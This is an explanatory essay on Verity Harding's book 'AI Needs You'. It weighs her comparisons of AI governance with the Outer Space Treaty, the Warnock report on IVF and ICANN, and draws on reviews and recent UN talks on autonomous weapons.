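# Verity Harding's "AI Needs You" and the lessons of past technology governance

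## The book, its author and its argument

*AI Needs You: How We Can Change AI's Future and Save Our Own* is a book for general readers about the politics of artificial intelligence. Its author, Verity Harding, is a British policy specialist and was the first global head of policy at DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Harding describes how governments handled three twentieth-century technologies (the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet) and concludes that democratic societies can also decide what AI is for and what limits it should have.

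Harding rejects both the comparison of AI's arrival with that of the atomic bomb and the claim that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Both ideas were common in public debate when the book came out in March 2024. People who warn of existential risk often have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. Harding does not side with the industry's enthusiasts either. Ruth Aylett, reviewing the book for the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, found neither "doomerism" nor the near-religious optimism of the big technology companies in it.

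### Career and publication

Harding studied history and began a career in politics as an adviser to Nick Clegg, Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015. Harding turned to technology because of a bill to update the security services' powers for the digital age. In *Who's responsible for AI?*, an interview published by Marshall (2024), Harding recalled a fraught argument over state overreach and a "huge deficit" of knowledge between the people who built technology and the politicians who had to regulate it.

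Harding then became Google's head of security policy in Europe. Between the two jobs, Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, had disclosed how much private communication the United States and its allies were collecting, and Harding had to explain digital privacy and security to politicians who were now far more suspicious. Her subjects included online extremism and encryption, according to ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme. She moved to DeepMind in April 2016, a month after the company's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as she recalled in *Beware the Squirrel* (Harding, 2023). At DeepMind she co-founded the policy and ethics research teams and the Partnership on AI, an organisation in which technology companies, civil society groups and academics study AI's effects on society.

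The book grew out of research that Harding began at Cambridge while on secondment from DeepMind, according to Jesus College, Cambridge's profile *Verity Harding*. In 2019 Harding and the economist Diane Coyle had held a workshop on whether the AI industry could learn from earlier inventions in public policy. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) then announced a year of comparative study. She has since left DeepMind and directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at Cambridge. She also founded Formation Advisory, a consultancy that advises chief executives and public figures on AI strategy, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding*.

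Harding argues for public control of AI after spending years shaping policy inside a leading laboratory, and her clients now include executives. This background gives her first-hand knowledge of how badly politicians and engineers understand each other. It also explains Aylett's complaint that the "we" of the book is "very much official society". The endorsements that Princeton University Press prints include one from Clegg, by then president of global affairs at Meta.

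The hardback of *AI Needs You* appeared on 12 March 2024. The bookseller Unity Books (2025) dates the paperback to 2 September 2025, and Harding's 2025 edition adds a new preface to the same six chapters. Harding told an interviewer (Marshall) that the manuscript was finished, or very nearly, when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that it needed little change because it already dealt with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In May 2023 Harding still spoke of writing the book, so some revision continued for months. The book's account of AI therefore largely reflects the technology of 2022 and early 2023. The historical chapters, which make up most of the book, are less likely to be out of date.

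### Four histories and four principles

*AI needs you* (Harding, 2024) opens with a chapter called "Shadow Self" and closes with "Lessons from History". The titles of the four historical chapters in between match, in order, the four principles for AI that Princeton University Press lists in its description of the book: AI should be peaceful in its intent, embrace limitations, serve purpose rather than profit, and rest on the trust of society.

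The chapter on space, "Peace and War", leads up to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a United Nations agreement that bars countries from claiming space or placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on celestial bodies. The chapter's principle is peaceful intent, and Aylett reads the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons as the present-day counterpart.

In "Science and Scrutiny" Harding discusses IVF and the Warnock Committee, the 1984 British inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. (Harding calls it the Warnock Commission.) The committee's best-known legacy is the fourteen-day rule, a legal ban on research on human embryos more than fourteen days after fertilisation. The book uses this history as its model of how a technology can be kept within limits. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2025) reports that Harding finds the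 closest parallel to AI here. The biotechnology debates of the 1970s and 1980s centred on corporate influence, an unknown future and what it means to be human, and Harding sees the same worries today.

Harding covers the internet in two chapters, divided by the attacks of 11 September 2001. "Purpose and Profit" covers the earlier years, when politicians, businesses and the engineers who ran the network worked out how to govern it. One result was ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names and addresses. "Trust and Terror" covers state surveillance after the attacks, Snowden's disclosures, and an economy that depends on companies harvesting personal data. Harding writes there that AI "is being built in an environment of shattered trust".

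The chapters on space and IVF offer models to copy, while much of the two internet chapters describes things going wrong, so the principles drawn from them are harder to apply. A government can write a ban on orbiting weapons or a fourteen-day limit into law and check whether people obey it, but no single rule makes a company put purpose before profit or makes citizens trust a state that has spied on them.

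### The argument in steps

Harding does not lay out the case as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction, from the structure of the book and from Harding's own summaries of it:

1. Political choices shape technologies.
2. Democracies have steered transformative technologies before.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that mattered.
4. So democracies can steer AI, and people without technical training should take part.

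Harding gives the reasons for the first premise most plainly in *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, a short summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club. Harding argues that inventors seldom work in isolation, and that politics and culture decide whose work gets money and how a society receives and regulates the result. In the histories, for example, President Kennedy's promise to put a man on the Moon within the decade "galvanised" space policy, in the words of Harding's 2020 essay, and the Clinton administration wanted a framework for the early internet that would suit its centrist "Third Way" politics. A related reason is that human beings build AI, so it takes on human flaws. After granting that AI is not human, Harding writes on page 12 of the book, "But it is us." Chesterman takes this to mean that a system that discriminates is usually reproducing a bias in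 the data that people fed into it.

Few people would deny the premise in this form, but it gives voters less influence than it might seem to. Funding was the strongest of the three levers in space exploration, because the American state paid for the rockets, but private money leads in AI. Chesterman cites a count by Stanford University's AI Index in which companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models of 2022. A government that does not pay for the research can still regulate, and its citizens can still accept or refuse a product, but both of these levers act after the technology already exists.

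Harding's second premise uses "steered" in a fairly weak sense, in which people agree on some workable boundaries early and leave later problems to later negotiators. In the 2020 essay, Harding granted that the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty foresaw neither cheap launches nor private companies able to explore space, and that the treaty is no help with orbital debris. She still counted it as a success because there was a common framework to build on by the time of the first Moon landing. This modest standard makes the premise easier to defend but supports only a weaker conclusion, which Harding seems to accept. In ai@cam's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023), an interview from the autumn before the book's publication, she thought a United Nations treaty on AI unlikely and looked instead to narrower cooperation, such as on climate science or against autonomous weapons.

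The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In her 2020 essay, Harding listed four similarities between AI and space: the size of the scientific advance, uncertainty about when and how it would come, worry about what could go wrong, and tension between great powers. In the book she goes further and calls AI, like space in the mid-twentieth century, "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman, who quotes the line, thinks it an exaggeration and adds that neither field was ever blank. Harding was more careful in the essay, where she warned that nobody can simply superimpose the lessons of the past on the present.

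The conclusion makes two claims, which need separate support. The first, that democracies can steer AI, depends on the histories, which may not establish it. Even if they do, they don't show that democracies will steer it, and Harding writes that there is today "neither the political will nor capacity" to lead in a way that would benefit humanity worldwide. The second claim, that people without technical training should take part, has a different basis. Harding is happy for an AI to recommend a television programme but much more nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer. Where to draw that line is a question about what people want from medicine and law, and in the interview with Marshall she said that technical knowledge sometimes does not help to answer it. She also complained of "gate-keeping" that persuades outsiders they have no right to an opinion. This reasoning would hold even if all the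 historical comparisons failed. The histories may support the second claim less well than the first, since Library Journal's *AI Needs You* lists their leading figures as people such as Kennedy, Warnock and the American politician Al Gore.

The "you" of the title is also narrower than it sounds. Chesterman observes that Harding often addresses citizens of Western democracies in particular and draws the cases mostly from the United States and Britain. Harding writes with affection for their institutions and describes the book as a "love letter to the painstaking and generally unglamourous world of policy-making".

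### When a historical analogy holds

A historical analogy, as used here, is an argument that what worked for an earlier technology can work for a new one because the two are alike in the respects that mattered. Showing that they are alike in those respects is the hard part. Any two large technologies have a good deal in common, so a long list of similarities proves little. A strong analogy identifies what produced the earlier success and shows that the new case has it too. An analogy is weak if it relies on superficial similarities or overlooks a difference large enough to have prevented the success.

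Great-power rivalry, for example, existed in 1967 and exists now, but it was an obstacle to the space treaty and cannot have caused it. The similarity shows only that rivalry need not prevent an agreement. The cause of the agreement is open to dispute. Harding credits political leadership and the drafters' willingness to accept a short, limited text, both of which present-day governments could in principle supply. Aylett points out in the Morning Star that only two relatively stable powers could reach space in the 1960s. If that made the agreement possible, no amount of effort can recreate the same condition for AI.

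Timing may also help explain the treaty's success. Harding praises it partly for coming before the Moon landing, when few interests had formed around the technology's use. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation, interviewed in Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty*, called this a key difference from AI, since algorithms are already everywhere and businesses increasingly rely on them. If the treaty had to come early to succeed, the comparison is weaker for AI as a whole, though it may still hold for uses that have not yet spread.

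The choice of cases also matters. Harding's 2020 plan included the European ban on genetically modified crops, a technology the public largely refused, but the finished book has no chapter on it. Chesterman calls the decision to start after the Second World War "somewhat arbitrary", and the same essay reviews a history by Waqar Zaidi of two earlier campaigns, between 1920 and 1950, that failed to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. How much such omissions damage the argument depends on its wording. One truly comparable success, even if hand-picked, is enough to show that democracies *can* steer a technology like AI, but showing that they are *likely* to would require counting the failures too. Harding's stated conclusion is mostly that they can, though the confidence with which she told Marshall's readers that "we can do it again" leans towards the claim that they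 are likely to.

Harding also judges analogies by their effect on the people who use them. In a later interview, the BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she objected to describing AI development as an arms race, a contest between states that one side must win, because "we're making it true by using the analogy". If she is right, politicians have reason to be careful about which comparisons they repeat. But this does not show that a more hopeful comparison is accurate, and the space, IVF and internet cases must still be judged by their likeness to AI, just as the atomic bomb must.

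## Limits agreed in advance: the Outer Space Treaty and IVF

In Harding's two most hopeful histories, governments set a limit before anyone had crossed it, and for years obeying it required little sacrifice. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up the idea of putting nuclear weapons into orbit before any country had done it. A British committee chose a fourteen-day limit for keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory at a time when no laboratory could keep one alive that long. The comparisons with AI depend heavily on whether limits that demand so little are still available.

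### From the Moon race to a treaty

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead. In April 1961 it put the first person into orbit, and six weeks later Kennedy promised a Moon landing. His motives were mostly competitive. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that he was "not that interested in space" and that the spending made sense only as a way to beat the Soviets.

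Yet in September 1963 Kennedy proposed to the UN General Assembly that the two countries go to the Moon together. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before, they had just agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Moon programme was expensive. The Soviet government did not take up the offer, Kennedy died two months later, and Congress barred NASA from paying for a joint landing with any communist country without congressional consent.

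In *International Cooperation during the Space Race*, Cross (2022) asks whether pursuing rivalry and cooperation at once was a strategy or bureaucratic muddle. Cross rejects both explanations, arguing that the leaders of the time genuinely wanted ways to end the Cold War and that Kennedy and Khrushchev left just enough room for diplomacy in space. Harding's reading is similar. According to Chesterman, her book credits Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson with weighing national defence against "greater ideals of international cooperation".

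The joint mission failed, but more modest steps succeeded. In October 1963 the General Assembly welcomed statements by both powers that they would not station nuclear weapons in space, and asked all other states not to do so either. A non-binding declaration of principles followed in December. The treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, turned much of this into law.

Both governments also had selfish reasons to sign. The United States wanted its reconnaissance satellites to pass over Soviet territory without legal challenge. Nobody knew who would reach the Moon first, so a ban on claiming it protected whoever lost. A bomb in orbit was also a poor weapon, since it passed over its target only at certain times and was harder to control and maintain than a missile in a silo. These interests are compatible with Harding's emphasis on leadership, but they suggest that anyone who wants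 an AI treaty would need to look for limits that the strongest states already find tolerable, as well as for better leaders.

### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves open

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and leaves every state free to take part, so no state may shut others out. Article II forbids any country to appropriate space or a celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. It does not settle who owns the minerals a company extracts there, and since 2015 American law has let American companies keep and sell them.

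The treaty's arms control provisions are in Article IV, which is stricter about the Moon and other celestial bodies than about the rest of space. On celestial bodies it allows only peaceful uses and bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres. Elsewhere in space, including orbits around the Earth, it forbids only the stationing of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The treaty therefore permits conventional weapons and military satellites in orbit. It also permits nuclear missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, because they are not stationed there. The Soviet Union soon tested this limit with a system that would send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit. In November 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced the system and said it did not break the treaty.

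In her 2020 essay, Harding treats this narrowness as "a feature and not a flaw", because a longer list of prohibitions might have produced no treaty. Her criticism that the treaty overlooks private companies is a little unfair, because Article VI makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. That may be the most useful clause for AI, because companies build most of it.

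The ban on orbiting nuclear weapons has held so far but is under strain. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban, after American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Barentine (2026) argues in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that space governance from the Cold War no longer serves its purpose.

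### Whether rivals can agree on AI

Harding infers from this history that hostile powers can agree on AI too. The treaty shows that compromise was possible when, as she writes in her summary of the book, the threat of nuclear war "was all too real". According to the Morning Star review, the book makes a narrower argument that a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, can succeed if the treaty could at the height of the Cold War.

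The phrase "height of the Cold War" makes the comparison seem somewhat stronger than it is. By 1967 the worst crisis was more than four years old, and the two rival governments had recently agreed to a test ban and a direct communications link.

Aylett objects that only two powers could then reach space. France had also launched a satellite, in 1965, but only two countries could plausibly have put bombs in orbit or people on the Moon. China, which had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, stayed outside the treaty until 1983, but this did little harm at first because it had no satellite until 1970. The objection is weaker for the most advanced AI models, which come mainly from the United States and China, than for autonomous weapons. Dozens of countries can buy or build armed drones, so a ban that only two of them observed would achieve little.

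Harding had hoped for cooperation on autonomous weapons, but the latest round of talks went badly. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

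*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text became weaker. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". In the early hours of Saturday, the majority offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether it would be binding. Russia still refused. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

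Under the final decision, government experts are to report in 2028. The United States had wanted five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Two EU diplomats cited in the same article said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules. In The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), the conference's Swiss chair called the outcome proof that diplomacy can still deliver "concrete results" in a divided world.

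Neither consensus rules nor rivalry can fully explain the failure. The UN committee that drafted the space treaty also worked by consensus, and in Geneva Washington and Moscow were broadly on the same side. Harding is right that enemies can agree, but in 2026 they agreed in not wanting a binding limit, whereas in 1967 both had wanted one. The weapons are also no longer hypothetical. Activists told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in conflict zones, though not widely. A ban now would take away weapons that armies are starting to rely on.

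The majority could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as other coalitions did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such a treaty can still stigmatise a weapon and bind many smaller armies, but it would not be an agreement between rivals like the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which Harding uses as an example.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron's government launched on 9 November 2026, also lacks leading signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), although the American treasury secretary joined the discussion. That report lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine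 of each, including Britain and Japan. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), citing a Canadian statement, notes that the call remains open to new signatories. This may explain the extra countries, but not why the Dutch copy lists one fewer company.

Its terms are also much weaker than those of Article IV. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to keep the ability to shut their models down, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The call does not forbid any particular kind of system. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, so it directly covers some of the companies that build the most capable models. The space treaty, by contrast, began with the states that had rockets and reached companies only through them. The American government has so far declined to play the role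 for AI that it played for space in 1967.

### Twelve years from a birth to a law

A single parliament could settle the rules for IVF, without agreement between rival powers. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in Oldham in July 1978. The government appointed Warnock's committee in 1982. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory licensing body for fertility treatment and embryo research, and a criminal penalty for keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond fourteen days.

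Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos, and four more objected to creating embryos for research. Parliament was more hostile. In February 1985 the Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have effectively banned embryo research, introduced by Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister then sitting as an Ulster Unionist. The bill failed only because its opponents used parliamentary procedure to delay it until time ran out.

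Scientists and patients' groups spent the next five years campaigning. Shortly before the decisive vote in April 1990, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London reported pregnancies from embryos tested to avoid inherited disease, which gave MPs a concrete benefit to consider. MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research up to fourteen days. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license clinics and laboratories.

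Harding believes the process worked because it took the politics out of the technology, according to the BCG Henderson Institute's summary of her interview. Aylett agrees in the Morning Star that it stopped IVF from being a "political punchbag" in Britain, as it still is in the United States. But the 1985 vote shows that the report did not calm the debate by itself. The committee's compromise was losing for a time, and it survived because people organised to defend it in an openly political fight. That history arguably fits Harding's larger case for public involvement better than describing the process as "depoliticising" does.

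### Why fourteen days

At about the fifteenth day after fertilisation, a faint band of cells called the primitive streak appears in the embryo and marks where the body will form. Until about then the embryo can still split into twins, so some people argued that there was not yet a single individual to protect. It also has no nervous system, so it cannot feel pain. These are reasons to set a limit in the third week or earlier, but not to choose day fourteen in particular. The committee accepted that development is continuous and that no one stage matters more than all the others.

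It chose a number anyway, because it thought the public needed the reassurance of a precise limit. The number is also easy to enforce, since an inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records without deciding the moral status of embryos. The 1990 Act forbids keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of fourteen days, not counting any time the embryo was frozen.

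AI regulators have tried something similar. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which also substitutes something countable for something hard to measure. But while embryos develop on the same timetable now as in 1984, developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computing, so a threshold for AI goes out of date even if nobody disputes the reasoning behind it.

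### Did the limit help research?

Harding argues that the legal and moral clarity Warnock provided encouraged investment and helped Britain's life sciences grow. She rejects the common claim that regulation kills innovation. In 2020 she had already argued that government guidance produced "authoritative regimes, on the basis of which further innovation was possible".

Most of the support for this comes from people close to the system. The regulator, the HFEA, credits the Act with a "robust but flexible" framework in *The regulation of scientific developments* (2022) and points to two firsts. Parliament legalised treatments that prevent a mother from passing on serious mitochondrial disease in 2015, and the HFEA licensed the Francis Crick Institute to edit genes in human embryos, work nobody had done outside China. *The Legacy of the Warnock Report* (2021), a scholarly chapter, finds it extraordinary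 that a system based on recommendations made six years after the first IVF birth has lasted so well. This is decent evidence that the rules lasted and did not prevent ambitious work, but it can't show what British science would have done under different rules.

Comparison with other countries complicates the claim. Germany also passed an embryo law in 1990, and it was as clear as Britain's but banned destructive research altogether. The United States has never had a national statute like Britain's, yet fertility treatment grew into a large industry there. So clarity alone does not seem to be what helps. The British law helped researchers chiefly because it permitted their work when the realistic alternative was Powell's ban. A comparable limit for AI companies would spare them something worse, and they have less reason to welcome one while no ban is close to passing.

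The fourteen-day limit also barely restricted scientists for a generation. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York became the first to report growing human embryos for twelve or thirteen days, and they stopped because of the rule. Pressure to extend the limit has grown since. In 2021 the main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket ban on growing embryos past fourteen days, and in late 2024 the HFEA backed an extension to 28 days, which would need a change in the law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, urged the government in June 2026 to "future-proof" the Act, because scientific advances were increasingly testing its boundaries. The chair of the council's working group on the fourteen-day rule argues in *Regulate to Innovate* (Devaney, 2026) that strong ethical principles support responsible innovation. The rule is now starting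 to restrict researchers, so the next few years will test Harding's claim better than the first thirty did.

Chesterman objects to the comparison for a different reason. Fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, a child for people who could not otherwise have one, which made it easier to debate and draw red lines beyond that goal. A general-purpose AI model has no such goal, and the same system may write software, give medical advice and help with fraud. The objection is strong, although the 1990 Act itself provided some of the clarity. Embryo research had several possible aims in the 1980s, and the Act listed the ones for which the regulator could grant a licence, such as treating infertility and understanding miscarriage. Governments could similarly license particular uses of AI, such as in medicine or policing. Licensing the underlying model would be much harder, because its developer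 cannot list in advance what people will do with it.

### The objection from speed

Britain passed a law on IVF twelve years after the first IVF birth. If a government took as long to legislate after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, its law would arrive in 2034. AI can change a lot in that time. Twelve years before the end of 2026, no program had beaten a top professional at Go, and nobody had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

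Harding answers that slow work makes rules last. In the book she praises the "careful setting of boundaries and pursuit of consensus", and in her 2020 essay she calls the Warnock inquiry critical to building agreement among both scientists and the public. Her argument has some merit, since a law rushed through in 1985 would probably have been Powell's. But her praise for the space treaty's drafters shows that she does not want regulators to wait for full understanding.

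The twelve years also look less forbidding when broken into stages. The government took four years to appoint an inquiry, which needed only two to report. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority, which applied the fourteen-day limit while Parliament argued, so researchers were working under a rule within about a year of the report. They had a strong motive to comply, because a scandal would have helped the people who wanted a ban. The technique was also used by only a small number of clinics and laboratories, whose staff knew one another.

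An inquiry and an interim regime are the parts that a government could most easily copy for AI. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked for the first, a commission like Warnock's to set an ethical framework for superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). The peer worried that Britain's AI Security Institute was working out what the technology does "rather than what it should do". The minister replied by pointing to the institute's scientific work. An AI system could pass a proposed limit before even a prompt commission had finished taking evidence. Warnock's inquiry did not face this difficulty, because embryo research stayed well short of the fourteen-day line throughout Parliament's debate.

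## Internet governance, public participation and the book's reviews

Orbiting weapons and embryo research were governed in advance, but the internet already had tens of millions of users when the American government began to decide who should run its address system. The government then took eighteen years to give up control of that system. AI is also already widely used, so in this respect the internet is the most realistic of Harding's comparisons. It is also a good test of her claim that ordinary people have a part to play, because ICANN gave the public a vote and then took it away.

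### What ICANN controls

Every device on the internet has a numerical address, and the domain name system translates memorable names into those numbers. To find a website whose name ends in .org, a computer may first query one of the root servers, at the top of the system, for the location of the .org directory. That directory then points to the servers for that site. ICANN manages the master list of endings, such as .org and .uk, approves changes to who runs them, and allocates blocks of numerical addresses to regional bodies.

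Whoever edits the master list could in principle make every address with a particular country's ending unreachable, so governments cared a great deal about who had that job.

### Eighteen years to let go

In the internet's early decades Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, maintained these lists under American government research contracts. This suited a network of researchers, but once businesses arrived in the 1990s, decisions about names also affected trademarks and markets. For *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in many of the disputes that followed. Mueller said that the engineers were extremely competent but were now making policy, and that a dispute over adding new domain endings led to ICANN's creation.

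In January 1998, Postel showed how informal the system was. He asked eight of the twelve organisations that ran root servers to take their copy of the list from him instead of from the government's contractor. They agreed, but he reversed the change within days, after the White House objected.

The Clinton administration invited the people who ran and used the internet to form a non-profit corporation that they could all accept. It wanted to avoid both ordinary regulation and control by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Postel assembled the first board of the new corporation, ICANN, "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily" in Mueller's words, and died that October as ICANN was starting up.

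The Commerce Department had meant to withdraw by the autumn of 2000, but few people trusted ICANN to be accountable. The department had approved ICANN on condition that it create a membership with some role in electing the board. ICANN delayed the vote, reduced the number of elected seats, and held an election in 2000. The winners included critics such as Karl Auerbach and Andy Müller-Maguhn, a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. According to Mueller, the rest of the board shut them out of decisions, and ICANN later abolished the elections. It offered open working groups and comment periods instead.

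Other governments had a different complaint, which was that a single state, the United States, oversaw the internet. Treaties had governed the telephone and postal networks for more than a century, as APNIC's *Internet governance in 2023* (2023) points out, so this arrangement was bound to cause trouble. A UN summit held in two parts, in 2003 and 2005, failed to end the American role, but it endorsed multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society make rules together.

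The dispute returned in December 2012 at an ITU conference in Dubai to revise the international telecommunications treaty. Eighty-nine states signed the new text and 55, including the United States and Britain, did not. Mueller recalls other governments attacking Washington for praising non-governmental control while keeping a special power for itself. He says the Obama administration became convinced that the best answer was to do what the United States had promised in 1998.

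Six months later, newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk and obtaining users' data from companies including Google and Facebook, and that its British counterpart was tapping undersea internet cables. America's power over ICANN played no part in this surveillance, but Mueller thinks it was not entirely unfair to link the two politically. In 2014 Brazil, whose president the NSA had spied on, hosted a conference where governments, businesses and civil society queued at separate microphones and took turns to speak.

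According to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*, the Commerce Department had announced in March 2014, a month before that conference, that it intended to hand over its role. ICANN first had to rewrite its bylaws to make the board more accountable. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans warned that Russia and China would gain control of the internet. The contract nevertheless expired on 1 October 2016, as Jett (2016) announced for ICANN in *Stewardship of IANA Functions Transitions to Global Internet Community*.

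### Addresses and uses

Harding concludes from this history that shared governance can work. She credits the result to "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms trying to make things work", a line Chesterman quotes. ICANN's later record partly supports her. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, ICANN refused to remove Russian domain names from the internet. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* presents this as evidence of ICANN's neutrality, but also lists failings, including slow policymaking and a controversy over the attempted sale of the organisation that runs .org.

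Harding also suggests ICANN as a possible model for international AI governance, according to Sue Halpern's essay in The New York Review of Books. In the Morning Star, Aylett objects that ICANN regulates only internet addresses, while the uses of the internet are "a much bigger can of worms". ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* support her point, since they forbid it to regulate the services that use internet addresses, or the content those services carry, beyond its narrow mission. CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* makes the same case against another writer who proposed ICANN as a model, arguing that ICANN manages addresses and should not control what people communicate through them.

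More fundamentally, an AI equivalent would lack the advantages that keep companies within ICANN's system. Almost everyone gains from a single list of internet names, since a rival list would cut its users off from part of the network, so ICANN seldom has to force anyone to stay. It can also take away a company's right to run a domain ending if the company breaks its contract. An AI developer does not need a place on any such list, and it may profit by ignoring a limit that its competitors obey. An ICANN for AI might manage technical standards, such as a shared format for labelling AI-generated images. But it would need the backing of governments, which ICANN's founders were trying to keep out, to restrain the companies that build the models.

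Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a former member of ICANN's board, reaches a similar view in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*. He still wants every group to take part, but he thinks AI needs rules much more than the internet did, because engineers could run the internet's address system day to day without high risks. The UN set up a panel of 40 scientific experts on AI in February 2026, and the United States voted against its appointment. Later that month a White House official said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

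Harding's other lesson from the internet is that democracies lost trust by spying on their own citizens and allies. She describes a breakdown between citizens and governments, and another between governments and powerful corporations. In ICANN's case, the disclosures about spying made it harder for the United States to present itself as a neutral steward. They were only part of the reason for the handover, though, because on Mueller's account the administration had already changed its mind after Dubai.

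Mueller interprets the same events differently from Harding. He warns against assuming that states should control AI, because they tend to put surveillance and rivalry ahead of the public good, and he suggests looking at industry self-regulation or new transnational bodies. Harding puts more faith in elected leaders. The history partly supports both views, since the US government created ICANN but also exploited the network it was supposed to look after.

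### How much can "you" do?

Harding advises readers to write to their elected representatives, speak to school officials, and join a union to make themselves heard, according to Mike Scialom's review on Nordot. These are modest steps, and the book's histories rarely show anyone taking them. Chesterman finds a strong "great man of history" thread in the book, running from three American presidents through Warnock and Margaret Thatcher to Al Gore. Fernandez Rysavy (2025), in *Review of AI Needs You*, reads the same cases as examples of many groups building consensus rather than a top-down approach.

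Both readings fit ICANN's history, but neither is about the general public. Most people in the meetings were engineers, lawyers, officials and company representatives. Mueller, who sympathises with the model, admits that "participation costs money" and takes time, so specialists and businesses with a financial interest end up doing most of it. When ordinary internet users got a vote, they chose critics, and ICANN stopped holding elections. This history is good evidence that people outside government can run something important, though not that the public can steer them.

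Many want to take part in the UN's preparations for a global dialogue on AI. Kleinwächter reports 368 requests to speak in the first round of online consultations and more than 1,500 written contributions. But the organisers of a consultation can ignore what they hear, as ICANN could with its comment periods. Many countries have even less say than the individuals Harding addresses, which is a further difficulty with the book's largely Western "you". Chesterman cites a UN advisory body's finding that all seven G7 members belonged to every prominent international AI initiative it examined, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none.

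Chesterman's most serious objection is that users have an interest in restraining AI companies but no leverage over them, while the companies have the leverage but no interest in limiting their own profits. This is persuasive about customers, because one person who cancels a subscription changes nothing, and many people use AI through an employer or a public service that they cannot easily leave. It is less persuasive about voters, whom Harding mainly has in mind, because a government can compel a company that no customer could influence. Chesterman also allows that organised users might do better, and notes that privacy movements have shifted markets at least modestly.

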